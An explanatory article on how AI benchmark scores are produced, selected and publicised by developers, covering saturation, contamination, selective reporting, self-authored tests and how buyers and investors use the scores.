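# AI benchmark scores as a competitive tool, and the reliability of what developers report

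## What a benchmark score is and how it reaches the public

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks and a scoring rule, which people use to compare models. The tasks may be chemistry exam questions, photographs to sort into categories or faults to repair in a computer program. The rule turns a model's answers into a single number, most often the percentage it got right. The word "benchmark" comes from land surveying, where a bench mark was a groove cut into a surface to support a levelling rod, and surveyors measured elevations from it (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025, *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*).

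Developers, the companies and laboratories that train and release AI models, use benchmark scores to present their products. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and their competitors usually announce a new model in a public post that includes a table of scores. *SLR-Eval* (2026), a paper on how well models design software, counted 39 releases by six developers in the year to 21 October 2026 that reported at least one public coding benchmark, or about one every nine days. Several people make choices that affect a score before it appears in such a table.

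### From the tasks to the headline

The people who write a benchmark's tasks make the first choices. In May 2026, Doroshenko (2026) listed ProgramBench, a benchmark of 200 tasks from Meta and Stanford University, in *AI Benchmark Digest*. In each task, the model receives a finished program in machine-readable form and its documentation, and must rewrite the program from scratch. The researchers who built the benchmark decided which programs to include and how much help to give. They chose open-source programs, whose original code anyone can read online, so some of that code may well be in developers' training data.

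A language model only turns text into more text. To work on a task like this it needs a harness, the software around a model during a test: prompts, tools, number of attempts, time limits and grading code. ProgramBench uses one called mini-SWE-agent, which lets a model issue commands to a computer. Whoever runs the test controls the harness, whether that is the benchmark's authors, an outside evaluator or the model's developer, and can reword the prompt, add a tool or allow more computing time. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), which compared successive models from Anthropic and OpenAI, held the prompts, harness and computing budget fixed because a newer model's better result might otherwise come from a more generous test.

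The grader comes next, and it can be an answer key, a program, a person or another model. ProgramBench uses a set of hidden tests to check how the rebuilt program behaves. A benchmark's authors decide how strict the grading is, and ProgramBench published results under two rules. Under the strict rule, GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, led a field of 13 with 0.5%, or one program out of 200. Under the looser rule, which also counts programs that pass most of the hidden tests, it led with 13.5%, or 27 programs. Both figures are correct, but readers will get quite different ideas of what the model can do if they see only one of them.

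The score is then the average of the marks. If task *i* earns a mark *m<sub>i</sub>* between 0 and 1, the score on *n* tasks is (*m*<sub>1</sub> + … + *m<sub>n</sub>*) / *n*. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) sets out when we can infer from such an average how the model would do on new tasks of the same sort. The test tasks must be independent of the model, so the model can't have been trained on them. They must also be drawn independently from one population of tasks, and there must be enough of them. Benchmark authors choose the formula and the mix of tasks, and the mix matters because an average can hide a weakness. A model that fails every question on one topic loses very little if the test has few questions on that topic.

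The developer then chooses which benchmarks to publish, which version of its model to enter and which rivals to compare it with. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) collected the benchmarks in 2025's launch announcements and describes them as a curated subset, unlikely to match the full set of tests that the company runs internally.

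Journalists who pick up benchmark scores can check them, put them in context or simply repeat them. The research that Baack and colleagues review is divided on how well journalists do. One analysis found that coverage often takes industry claims at face value, while a study of three newspapers found that reporting does not necessarily add to the hype.

Scores also end up on leaderboards, which are public rankings of models by score or rating. Some leaderboard owners run the tests themselves. Artificial Analysis, an independent organisation, runs the same set of tests on every widely available model. The owner decides which models to list, which tests to count and when to change either, and these decisions can shift a model's rank without any change in the model. Artificial Analysis rescales its overall index whenever it revises the tests, so *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence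 Capital* (2026) had to build a separate measure to compare models over time. Google, itself a developer, runs a leaderboard for Android programming. In one day in July 2026, according to the Android Developers' *Changelog* (2026), it added a batch of new models, archived several older ones and moved the benchmark to a different software framework.

### Four terms for what can go wrong

A benchmark is saturated when the top models score so close to the maximum that their scores no longer distinguish them. MNIST, a set of handwritten digits that was once an important test for new methods, is now saturated. The best systems read about 99.87% of the digits correctly.

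*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for measuring saturation. It divides the gap between the best and fifth-best scores on a benchmark by the random error expected in that gap. The result, *R*, is used to compute an index, exp(−*R*²), which is near 0 when the scores clearly separate the top five models and near 1 when they do not. By this measure, 29 of 60 well-known language benchmarks showed saturation.

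The count depends on an assumption about noise. Akhtar and colleagues treat a test of *n* tasks as if it had only √*n*, so that very large tests do not dominate. If the best model scores 95% on a 400-question benchmark and the fifth scores 91%, their method gives an index of 0.78, which they class as high saturation. Counting all 400 questions gives less than 0.01, and the models look clearly different. When they checked the effect of this change across the benchmarks, the order hardly altered, but only 18% stayed in the same band, and most of the others moved to a neighbouring one. "Nearly half" is therefore best read as a rough figure. There is little dispute that many popular tests no longer separate the best models, and Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues (2026) state in *Position* that the leading ones had largely saturated by mid-2026.

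Contamination is the presence of a benchmark's tasks or answers in a model's training data. *大模型的进步，为什么越来越难衡量了？* (2026), from the Chinese news site Huxiu, recounts a case from an OpenAI audit in which GPT-5.2 passed a coding task by recalling a parameter name that the task did not mention and that programmers added to the code only later. Contamination breaks the first of Freiesleben and Zezulka's conditions, and the score then reflects memory as well as skill.

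Construct validity is the extent to which a test measures the ability that people take it to measure. ImageNet, for instance, tests how well a model sorts photographs into set categories. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2022) objects to treating success on it as progress in "visual understanding" at large. The score may be an accurate measure of sorting, but using it as evidence of understanding requires a separate argument, which benchmark authors often leave out. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) cites a review of 445 language-model benchmarks in which more than half either relied on a contested definition of the ability being tested or did not define it.

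Reliability of reporting is how far other people can reproduce a published score, and how far the score supports the comparison drawn from it. *A Statistical Audit of Physical AI Benchmark Redundancy* (2026) gathered 405 published scores for models that deal with the physical world, and used medians for 25 of them because the published values conflicted. Two honest teams can get different numbers by using different harnesses, so a conflict does not show that anyone misreported. But a buyer who sees only one of the numbers cannot tell that another exists.

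### Goodhart's law

These faults would do less damage if nobody had a stake in the result. Thomas (2019), in *The problem with metrics is a big problem for AI*, quotes the usual wording of Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The economist Charles Goodhart was writing about monetary policy, and later authors, including Keith Hoskin in 1996, generalized his observation. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* identifies at least four mechanisms behind the law. For published scores, it is usually enough to distinguish targets that improve the skill from targets that improve only the number.

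A developer that wants a higher score on a coding benchmark might train its model on more and better programming exercises. If the model then writes better code for customers too, the score rose because the skill did, and aiming for a higher score was harmless or even useful. It is harmful when the score rises without an improvement in skill. *Benchmarks Are Bad*, an essay on computer hardware, makes the same distinction for chips. Once a benchmark becomes important, engineers tune compilers and power limits to suit it, and some of that work makes real programs run faster while some speeds up only the benchmark.

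Many cases fall in between. Baack and colleagues distinguish a milder kind of optimisation, in which developers know how a test works and prepare for it, from a severe kind, in which they train models on its contents. Preparing for the format is hardly fraud, but part of the gain may disappear when a customer words the problem differently.

A launch announcement cannot show whether a higher score reflects a real improvement or memorised answers, since both produce the same figure. New tasks that require the same skill can, because only a real improvement carries over to them. Such tasks are harder to write, however. Lambert (2026), in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma*, argues that the field knows much more about raising scores than about building meaningful tests for the most advanced models. If so, efforts to raise scores will tend to outpace the means of checking them.

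### From research tool to company announcement

Benchmarks began as a way for a funder to judge the research it was paying for. From the 1960s, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, gave leading AI researchers large grants with few conditions. *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024) quotes an official history which says that programme managers, who often lacked the expertise to judge the work, relied on the speakers' "body language, perspiration, and nervousness". In 1985, with little money left for the field, a manager, Allen Sears, proposed a contest in which teams would run their systems on data they had not seen. The most accurate system would win the grant, and every team would have to share its methods.

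The first contest, on speech recognition, took place in 1987. According to Koch and Peterson, a statistical system from the company BBN narrowly beat a rule-based one from Carnegie Mellon University, to general surprise, and the statistical approach won decisively against more competitors the next year.

That first test was loosely controlled. *Test Procedures for the March 1987 DARPA Benchmark Tests* (Pallett, 1987) records that the National Bureau of Standards, a government body, chose two sets of 100 recorded sentences, one for systems trained on a particular speaker's voice and one for systems meant to understand any speaker. Each team could score its results with its own software and had considerable freedom in choosing a grammar, the rules that limit which words can follow which. Some of the grammars already fitted a stock of sentences that included the test material. In present-day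 terms, the teams used different harnesses, and the answers had leaked into some of the grammars. A narrow win under those conditions proves little, so the clearer result of 1988 deserves more weight.

But the bureau had no speech recogniser to sell. It recorded the weaknesses, collected the teams' data for its own analysis and, as Pallett (1989) reports, later developed uniform scoring software. Vendors were also making claims in this period, and Saras Institute slides on the history of speech technology list commercial claims of "99%+ correct" alongside the DARPA tests. A funder who doubted such a claim could now compare it with the test results.

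The method spread to other parts of the field. Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, a summary of the computer scientist Moritz Hardt's book, describes it as splitting the data in two, letting people do as they like with the training half, and ranking the models on the other. Researchers began to keep leaderboards, and over time a record score became almost a requirement for publishing at the main conferences. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet achieved a breakthrough error rate on ImageNet. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025) describes this result as the widely acknowledged start of the turn to deep learning, the technique behind today's models. In Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), Hardt calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning" and argues that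 they drove progress despite their flaws.

Deep learning needed data and computing power on a scale that large technology companies could best afford. Koch and Peterson describe how these companies began to displace government as the main outside influence on the field. AlexNet's developers presented their result at a scientific conference, but Baack and colleagues find that comparisons between models have since largely moved from the peer-reviewed literature to press releases and company blogs.

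Peer review was slow and let through many weak benchmarks, but a reviewer could at least ask for a missing comparison before the paper came out. In 1987 the organisation paying for the work ordered the test, and a separate body chose the questions. A developer today can test its own model, choose which results to report, and publish them on launch day to help sell the model.

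## Why test results help sell AI models

Buyers find it hard to judge a language model before they use it. Economists call this kind of product an experience good. A short demonstration reveals little about whether a model will read a company's contracts correctly, because the model can handle ten examples well and fail on the eleventh. For a proper trial, the company has to collect samples of its own work, decide what a good answer looks like and pay people to mark the results.

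Buyers also have many models to choose from, and the selection keeps changing. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) studied OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can reach almost every commercial model through one connection. The number of models there rose from about 253 to more than 651 between January and December 2025, and all ten of December's most used models had come out after February. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* followed the leading versions of four developers' models on the same marketplace. Over its life, each version faced between 48 and 74 releases of comparable or better rivals, or more than one every two weeks. A buyer who spent a month on a careful trial would end it with at least two new models untested.

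A published score is easy to read and puts competing models on one scale, so buyers can use it instead of testing the models themselves, which few have time to do.

### Disclosure and silence

In separate 1981 papers, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom worked out when a seller will publish even a poor test result. In the basic version of their argument, buyers know the result exists, publishing is free, and the seller can stay silent but cannot lie.

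Suppose that developers' scores on a test are spread evenly from 0 to 100. If nobody publishes, buyers expect 50 from everyone, so every developer with more than 50 gains by publishing. The developers who stay silent then average 25. Once buyers lower their expectation to 25, developers who scored between 25 and 50 publish too. The average of the rest falls to 12.5, then to 6.25, and so on, until only a developer with a score of 0 has nothing to gain. Economists call this process unravelling, and it needs no law because buyers' suspicion is enough to make developers publish.

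The argument fails when buyers do not know whether a result exists, as Ronald Dye showed in 1985 for company managers who may or may not hold private information. Suppose that only half of the developers, chosen by chance, have run the test, and that buyers cannot tell which half. A silent developer may be hiding a bad score or may have no score to hide, so buyers can no longer assume the worst. A developer will now publish only a score above some cut-off *t*, and *t* must equal the average quality of everyone who stays silent. With scores written as fractions, the silent group consists of the untested half, who average 1/2, and the tested developers below *t*, who average *t*/2:

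*t* = (1/2 × 1/2 + 1/2 × *t* × *t*/2) / (1/2 + 1/2 × *t*)

This simplifies to *t*² + 2*t* − 1 = 0, so *t* is about 0.41. Developers that score below 41 withhold their results, and buyers treat them as if they had scored 41. If buyers knew that nine developers in ten had run the test, the cut-off would fall to 24. Withholding a weak score therefore helps a developer more when buyers are less sure that it has a score to report.

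AI developers are closer to this second case. Buyers know that a developer ran some tests, but seldom which ones, or on how many versions of the model. A developer might stop reporting a benchmark because its model scored poorly or because the test is no longer useful, and buyers can't tell which from the missing score alone. For example, OpenAI no longer reports scores on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, according to PitchBook (2026), which analyses private companies for investors. A developer gains little by hiding a weak result on a test that an outside evaluator such as Artificial Analysis will run anyway, but it has more freedom to hide results on other tests.

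### Where the effort goes

Disclosure theory takes the quality of the product as given. In a 1991 paper, Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom asked what a worker does when the employer can measure only some parts of the job. Strong rewards for the measured parts draw effort away from the rest, so an employer may do better with weaker rewards or a fixed wage. Teachers whose pay depends on pupils' test results, for example, have a reason to spend less time on whatever the tests leave out. An AI developer makes a similar choice when it divides engineers and computing time between improving a model and raising its scores.

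The following calculation uses invented numbers for illustration. A unit of general improvement raises both the model's real quality and its score by 1. A unit of test-specific work, such as practice on the format of a benchmark's questions, raises the score by *k* but leaves quality unchanged. A share *s* of demand comes from buyers who run their own trials and respond to quality, and the remaining 1 − *s* comes from buyers who respond to the published score.

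General improvement appeals to both groups, so a unit of it brings a return of *s* + (1 − *s*) = 1. A unit of test-specific work appeals only to the second group and brings (1 − *s*)*k*. The developer does better with test-specific work when

(1 − *s*)*k* > 1, which is the same as *s* < 1 − 1/*k*.

With *k* = 2, test-specific work is worthwhile as long as buyers who run their own tests make up less than half of demand. With *k* = 4, meaning a benchmark that is easier to prepare for, the threshold rises to three quarters. With *k* = 1 or less, test-specific work is never worthwhile. The incentive to do it would therefore weaken if buyers did more of their own testing or if benchmarks were harder to prepare for.

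Real developers can divide their time between the two kinds of work, and usually would, because the first weeks of preparation for a test probably help more than later ones. The calculation also covers only the first sale. A customer who finds a model worse than its score may go elsewhere next time, and a developer that expects this will behave as if *s* were larger.

### How companies say they choose

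The best-known evidence on corporate buyers comes from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z). For *How 100 Enterprise CIOs Are Building and Buying Gen AI in 2025*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) surveyed 100 chief information officers, who run their companies' computer systems, across 15 industries and drew on conversations with more than two dozen buyers. They report that companies increasingly use outside rankings such as LM Arena (now called Arena) as a first filter. They compare these rankings with the "Magic Quadrant", a chart from the research firm Gartner that companies have long used to shortlist software. Companies then run their own tests and gather feedback from staff, and one buyer said it was "hard to pick without really trialing things".

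a16z has a stake in the answer. It is an investor in OpenAI, as The Decoder's *OpenAI still leads enterprise AI, but Anthropic is gaining fast* points out. In May 2025, a month before the survey appeared, it also co-led a funding round for the company behind Arena, which sells evaluation services to developers. A finding that buyers rely on Arena suits a firm that owns part of it. The buyers' remarks about the limits of rankings do not, which is some reason to trust them.

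The use of scores as a filter complicates the illustration above. A company may carefully test three models it picked from a ranking, but never try a better model that scored lower. Developers would therefore have a reason to raise their scores even if every company ran its own trials.

Once a model is on the shortlist, other things count. Wang and colleagues found that security and cost had become more important relative to accuracy, and one executive told them that "for most tasks, all the models perform well enough now". Past investment and habit also matter. A company that has written pages of instructions to suit one model must rewrite and recheck them if it changes supplier, which is hardest with agents, systems in which a model carries out many steps by itself. Many of the executives had bought the business version of ChatGPT because their employees already knew and liked it.

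a16z's next survey, of 100 executives at companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue, points the same way. According to The Decoder, 65% preferred products from established vendors, for reasons that included trust and easier purchasing. Only 46% of OpenAI's customers were using its newest models, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.2 Pro, and many companies stayed with older models that "work well enough". Anthropic's customers were quicker to move, with 75% running one of its two most advanced models. A record score on a new version does little to win over a customer who is content with the old one.

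Some people choose models with little regard for rankings. In *The Trust Paradox*, Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin (2026) interviewed eight computer science researchers, mostly doctoral students, recruited through the University of Waterloo and personal contacts. Five had known little or nothing about leaderboards for language models. Seven chose models mainly on the advice of colleagues and other people they trusted, and one estimated that 90% of their use came from recommendations. The participants distrusted the rankings but still treated them as a rough guide. Eight academics don't represent corporate buyers well, and a colleague's advice may itself start from a leaderboard. But the interviews show how a score can influence people who never look it up, and how easily a model can spread without a score.

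### What buyers do on a marketplace

OpenRouter publishes records of actual model use, which can differ from what people say about their choices. Its customers are mostly app developers, who can switch models by changing a single line of text. The records exclude large companies with negotiated contracts and people who use ChatGPT or Claude directly. The data therefore describe the buyers who can most easily switch in response to a better score, a lower price or their own experience.

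At first sight, these buyers care surprisingly little about price. Demirer and colleagues compared open models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, with closed ones, which only the developer and its partners offer. At the same benchmark score, an open model cost 87% less, yet closed models handled 60% to 75% of the text for most of 2025. Nagle and Yue (2025) put the closed share at 80% on average, with closed models costing six times as much as open ones. The investor Tunguz (2025) calls this "weak price elasticity", meaning that even very large price differences do not fully shift demand.

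If buyers had chosen by score and price alone, they would have taken the cheaper model. Demirer and colleagues offer two explanations for why they did not. The benchmarks may miss differences in ability that matter to users, or users may value open models less because of a weaker brand, worse support or doubts about privacy.

Buyers respond much more strongly when the price of a single model changes. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI temporarily discounted two of its GPT-5.6 models, Terra and Luna. According to OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox*, daily use rose 5.6-fold for Terra and 13.8-fold for Luna, but only 1.1-fold for Sol, which was not discounted. Most of the share OpenAI gained came from other developers. Publicity for the offer may explain part of the jump, but the contrast suggests a flaw in the comparison between open and closed models. Expensive models may be better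 in ways that benchmarks do not measure, so buyers who look indifferent to price may be paying for quality. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* gives this warning about its own estimate that a version priced 1% higher gets about 0.7% less use.

Many buyers also try more than one model. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* reports that the share of firms on Microsoft's Azure cloud service using several models in a month rose from about 25% in mid-2023 to about 50% in mid-2025. Most of those firms still sent over 90% of their requests to a single model. Demirer and colleagues read this as experimentation, which would mean that many buyers test models for themselves. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because OpenAI's models were the only widely used ones on Azure at the time, so firms were largely comparing one developer's products with each other. *Demand for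 LLMs* (2025) found that apps on OpenRouter, which offers a wider choice, commonly use several models at once.

New models win customers quickly and lose them almost as fast. Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025), in *State of AI*, a study by staff of OpenRouter and a16z, found that use of open models jumped when a major one came out and stayed up after the first weeks. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* tracked the revenue share of versions that ranked in the top tenth for capability at launch, starting from about the fifth week, when customers had had time to adopt them. The median version lost half its share within 12 weeks and three quarters within 20. After a year it kept about 4%.

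Newer versions from rival developers took roughly four fifths of the market share that leading versions lost. That fraction depends on the method and drops to about two thirds under a different definition of a leading version. A version's share can fall without its income falling, because the marketplace grew about twelvefold over a typical version's first year. Among leading versions still on sale after a year, the median earned only 8% less than at the start.

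Demirer and colleagues looked at shorter periods, about 20 days either side of a launch, and found less damage to rivals. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, use of its older Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell by almost as much as use of the new model rose, while use of other developers' models hardly changed. The two findings are compatible because customers may switch to a familiar developer's new version within days but take months to change supplier. A rival can also lose share of a growing market without losing any existing business.

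Launches matter to developers because each model version has a short life. If customers do not shortlist a model in its first weeks, a stronger rival may appear before they test it. Benchmark scores are among the few things a developer can show customers on the first day.

### Does the score sell, or the quality behind it?

Models with higher scores sell better. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* compared models' use on OpenRouter with a measure of capability it built from Artificial Analysis's test results. Among versions from the same developer, and after adjusting for price, speed and other features, a version one standard deviation (a measure of the typical spread between models) more capable had about 15 times the share of use. The effect was largest in programming, where a wrong answer can break a product, and smallest in trivia.

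This does not show that buyers follow scores, because a model that writes better code will usually score higher on coding tests, and a customer who has never seen a leaderboard may choose it after trying it. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* uses scores as a measure of quality and checks that measure in three ways. The first check removes the influence of each developer's brand in each quarter, the second uses only tests of knowledge or only tests of models acting as agents, and the third substitutes an index from a different evaluator, Epoch AI. The estimate holds in all three. Isolating the effect of a score would require comparing equally good models with different published scores. None of these checks does that, and neither do the surveys or the other usage studies.

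Researchers could come close to measuring how much scores affect sales. When an evaluator revises its index, some models might move up without having changed. If those models then gained customers, the ranking would be the likely cause. A marketplace could also show scores to a random half of its visitors and hide them from the rest.

Benchmark scores only partly explain a model's price and how much people use it. Across 152 models, Demirer and colleagues found that each additional point on the Artificial Analysis index was associated with a price about 3.9% higher, but the index alone accounted for only a tenth of the variation in price. Models with nearly the same score could differ in price a hundredfold. In December 2025 the best model scored above 0.7 on the index, rescaled from 0 to 1, but models that scored about 0.6 or less processed nine tenths of the text on OpenRouter. Programmers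 used models with an average score of 0.51, and translators used models with an average of 0.32. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash was well behind the leaders at release but succeeded because it was fast and cheap.

The evidence supports a strong association between scores and sales, but it does not show that scores have become more important. Wang and colleagues describe a growing use of outside rankings between their 2024 and 2025 surveys, but they asked about only one stage of the purchase, and did so on behalf of an investor in a ranking. Usage data point the other way. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* reports that a model version one standard deviation more capable than another had about 24 times the market share until May 2025, and about 13 times afterwards. At the same time, use became concentrated on a few leading models of similar ability, and small differences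 in score do little to help buyers choose among them. In July 2026, Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) reported that customers had recently become much more interested in price.

### Investors

Investors face a similar problem to buyers, because they must judge a developer by what its future models will earn. PitchBook's analysts use a benchmark for part of that judgement. They gave Anthropic 9.0 for "moat durability", meaning how well it can hold off competitors, and the first evidence they cited was that its Claude Opus 4.8 had scored 69.2% on SWE-bench Pro, a coding test, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had scored 58.6%. The analysts called SWE-bench Pro "the benchmark most correlated with real-world coding performance". Their assessment also relies on business figures, including Anthropic's more than 1,000 customers with contracts worth over $1 million a year.

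Current sales explain little of what investors pay for frontier AI companies, which leaves room for such arguments. *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?* (2026) compares the companies' valuations in their spring 2026 funding rounds with their annualized revenue at the time. OpenAI's valuation was 35.5 times its revenue, and Anthropic's was at most about 20.5 times. At those prices, investors are paying mainly for future growth, so anything that raises their hopes for growth, including a benchmark lead, could raise the valuation.

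It is harder to show that a benchmark score affected the price investors paid. *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?* warns that business news published after a funding round cannot establish what investors knew when they agreed the price. The same caution applies to a launch announcement made close to a funding round. PitchBook's rating shows that professional analysts cite benchmark leads when they assess a company, but it does not show that those leads affect the company's price.

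A benchmark lead is also a questionable measure of how long a developer's advantage will last, because the score belongs to a single version of a model. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* estimates that a leading version loses about 96% of its revenue share in a year, while the know-how that a developer carries into its next versions loses 40% to 50% of its value. An investor who takes the score as a sign of lasting advantage is assuming that the developer can produce the next leading version too.

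## Which tests developers choose to show, and who writes them

Buyers and investors who compare models by their scores mostly rely on tests that the developers picked. Baack and colleagues collected the benchmarks in launch announcements from 2025 to see which tests developers picked and whether those tests allow models to be compared. They chose 11 developers that ranked high in Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on users' votes, and had models listed as notable in Stanford's *AI Index*. Seven are Western (the Allen Institute for AI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI) and four are Chinese (Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek and Z.ai).

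The researchers went through the announcements of 139 model releases by hand and recorded every benchmark they found, 231 in all. Twenty-seven releases mentioned none. They counted variants of a test as one benchmark unless the variants worked in fundamentally different ways. One researcher then sorted the benchmarks into 22 categories by what each benchmark's authors claim it measures, and the others reviewed the result. They also recorded how developers described each benchmark. They published all of this as the Benchmarking-Cultures-25 dataset.

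### Few tests in common

Of the 231 benchmarks, 146 (63.2%) appeared in the announcements of only one developer, and 89 (38.5%) appeared in only one release. These percentages make the announcements look more different than they are, because a test that one developer used once counts as much as a test that every developer used. The 89 benchmarks that appeared in only one release account for at most 13% of all mentions in the dataset, based on the frequencies that Baack and colleagues publish.

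Even so, the overlap between announcements is small. The most popular test, AIME 2025, is a set of problems from an American high-school mathematics competition. It appeared in 46.8% of the announcements, and the tenth most popular test appeared in 24.5%. If developers chose their tests independently, two announcements picked at random would both include AIME 2025 about 22% of the time, and both include the tenth test about 6% of the time. Western and Chinese developers also favour different tests. MMMU, a set of college-level questions that combine text and images, ranked second among Western developers and thirtieth among Chinese ones.

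Some of this variety is harmless. The dataset covers models that generate images, audio and video as well as text, and a test of image generation is irrelevant to the announcement of a model that generates only text. Tests also go out of date. Developers were starting to sell agents in 2025, and all 12 of the dataset's benchmarks for strategic planning date from that year.

It is harder to find a harmless reason for how developers label benchmarks. LiveCodeBench describes itself as a coding benchmark, but only 53.7% of the announcements that used it presented it as one. DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai sometimes listed it under "Reasoning". xAI moved it from "Coding" to "Cost-efficient Intelligence", and Alibaba listed it at different times under instructions, "post-training" and "text". A buyer who compares two developers on "reasoning" may therefore be comparing a programming test with a physics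 exam.

The broadest labels are the least justified by what the tests contain. About three quarters of the announcements included at least one of the five most popular tests of general knowledge and reasoning. One of these, GPQA Diamond, is 47% chemistry, 43% physics and 10% biology. Researchers wrote it for experiments on how people can supervise an AI system whose answers they cannot easily check, which required hard questions. Another of the five, Humanity's Last Exam, is 41% mathematics. A model can do well on either test and still be poor at history or law.

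The dataset covers only one year, so it cannot show whether developers have become more selective. It also leaves out model cards, the technical documents that accompany many releases, and a test missing from an announcement may well appear there. This matters especially for safety, which none of the 231 benchmarks addresses. One person sorted the benchmarks, so the categories are less certain than the counts, although some are easy to check, such as LiveCodeBench's classification as a coding test.

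### How two rival tables can both be true

A developer can mislead readers with its choice of tests even if every number it publishes is correct. Suppose two developers have equally good models and run the same 20 tests. Chance decides which model wins each test, and each model wins ten. Developer A publishes the ten tests its model won, and Developer B publishes the other ten. Both tables are accurate, and each shows its developer's model leading on every test. The tables have no tests in common, so a reader who compares them will not find a contradiction.

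Two equally matched models split 20 tests exactly ten–ten only about 18% of the time, but selective reporting does not depend on an even split. Each model wins at least eight tests in 74% of cases and at least five in nearly 99%. Developers of weaker models can also report selectively, since a model that wins only three tests in ten can still expect to win six of the 20.

Such a table is misleading because the developer chose the rows after seeing the results. If it had named ten tests in advance, a model no better than its rival would have led on all ten about once in 1,024 tries, so leading on all ten would have been strong evidence that it was better. A developer that picks ten tests out of 20 afterwards can show its model leading on all ten whenever it wins at least ten of the 20, which a model evenly matched with its rival does 59% of the time.

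The leads may also look convincing. If two models are equally good and each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 2 points, the winner of a test leads by 2.3 points on average. Both tables would then show an average lead of that size.

Real models are seldom equally good at everything, which makes it easier for developers to choose tests that favour their own. Epoch AI's *AI in math*, a page that collects the research organisation's findings about mathematics, reports separate indexes for different skills. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 on the mathematics index, but it scored 164 on software engineering, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 167. OpenAI would therefore look better in a table with many mathematics tests, and Anthropic in one with many coding tests, and neither company would have to make a conspicuous omission.

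Launch announcements usually fall between this worked example and full disclosure. In April 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) opened with a table of nine benchmarks, and an OpenAI model had the highest score on every one. The table left out SWE-Bench Pro, the coding test that PitchBook's analysts considered the best guide to real-world performance. The text below the table gave GPT-5.5's score on that test, 58.6%, without a rival's score for comparison. Only a longer table near the end showed that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 had reached 64.3%. OpenAI did disclose its rival's higher score, but someone who stopped at the first table would have thought that GPT-5.5 led in coding.

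The same table compared OpenAI's models with two rivals, Claude Opus 4.7 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, but five of the rivals' 18 cells were empty. The German technology site heise online noted the gaps that day in *OpenAI introduces GPT-5.5*, writing that comparability was limited and that a reliable assessment would need independent tests.

OpenAI was more forthcoming five months later. Its model announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, includes at least five rows in which a Claude model did better. On Humanity's Last Exam, GPT-6 Astra scored 57.2% and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 65.0%. Two of the other rows are overall indexes from Artificial Analysis, which anyone could have looked up.

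However, five of the nine benchmarks in April's opening table were missing. One was GDPval, a test of professional tasks in 44 occupations, on which GPT-5.5 had come first with 84.9%. The news site EconoTimes (2026) also noted its absence. Another was Expert-SWE, OpenAI's own coding test. Readers cannot tell whether weak results were the reason. According to disclosure theory, this uncertainty is why such omissions do the seller little harm.

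### Tests that developers write themselves

Baack and colleagues found 36 benchmarks that a developer had written, wholly or in part, and then used to score its own models. OpenAI accounted for ten of them. Roughly half of the 36 were new in 2025, which suggests that the practice is growing, though a single year of announcements is weak evidence of a trend. Company researchers have also overtaken university researchers as benchmark authors, with 43.9% of authors across the whole dataset working in industry and 39.0% in academia. For the 2025 benchmarks that Western developers used, industry's share of authors was 64.5%.

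A developer that writes its own test decides what counts as a good answer, and will naturally think first of what its own model is meant to do. It also has the tasks before anyone else. According to *VERA-MH* (2026), a paper that introduces a test of how chatbots handle mental-health conversations, a developer has good reason to release a new test with a new model if the model has saturated the old tests or can do something they do not cover. But a joint release can also signal superiority, especially when the new model scores highest, which the paper considers likely to result from access to the test during training. The paper offers no measurements to support this, and it recommends a competing test, but the suspicion is reasonable, and a developer could answer it by letting others run the test.

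Many AI developers write benchmarks themselves. OpenAI wrote SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, and other developers adopted it so widely that it became the eighth most popular benchmark of 2025. When a test is public, rivals can run it and researchers can look for bad questions, so they have a chance of finding out if the developer that wrote it designed it to favor its own models.

Nobody outside a company can check its score on an internal test. OpenAI describes its internal test Expert-SWE as a set of long coding tasks that it estimates would take a person a median of 20 hours. GPT-5.5 scored 73.1% and the previous model, GPT-5.4, scored 68.5%. OpenAI gave no score for any other company's model. Outsiders do not know how many tasks there are, how OpenAI grades them, or whether it would accept a different solution. The two scores may be good evidence that OpenAI's models have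 improved by OpenAI's standards, but they do not help a customer choose between GPT-5.5 and Claude.

The GPT-6 Astra announcement goes further and includes rivals' scores on internal tests. On "Internal Database Migration Tasks", OpenAI reports 63.9% for its own model and 57.8% for Claude Fable 5.1. This looks more useful than a table with empty cells, but it requires more trust from the reader because OpenAI wrote the tasks, set up the competitor's model and marked the answers, and Anthropic cannot repeat the run.

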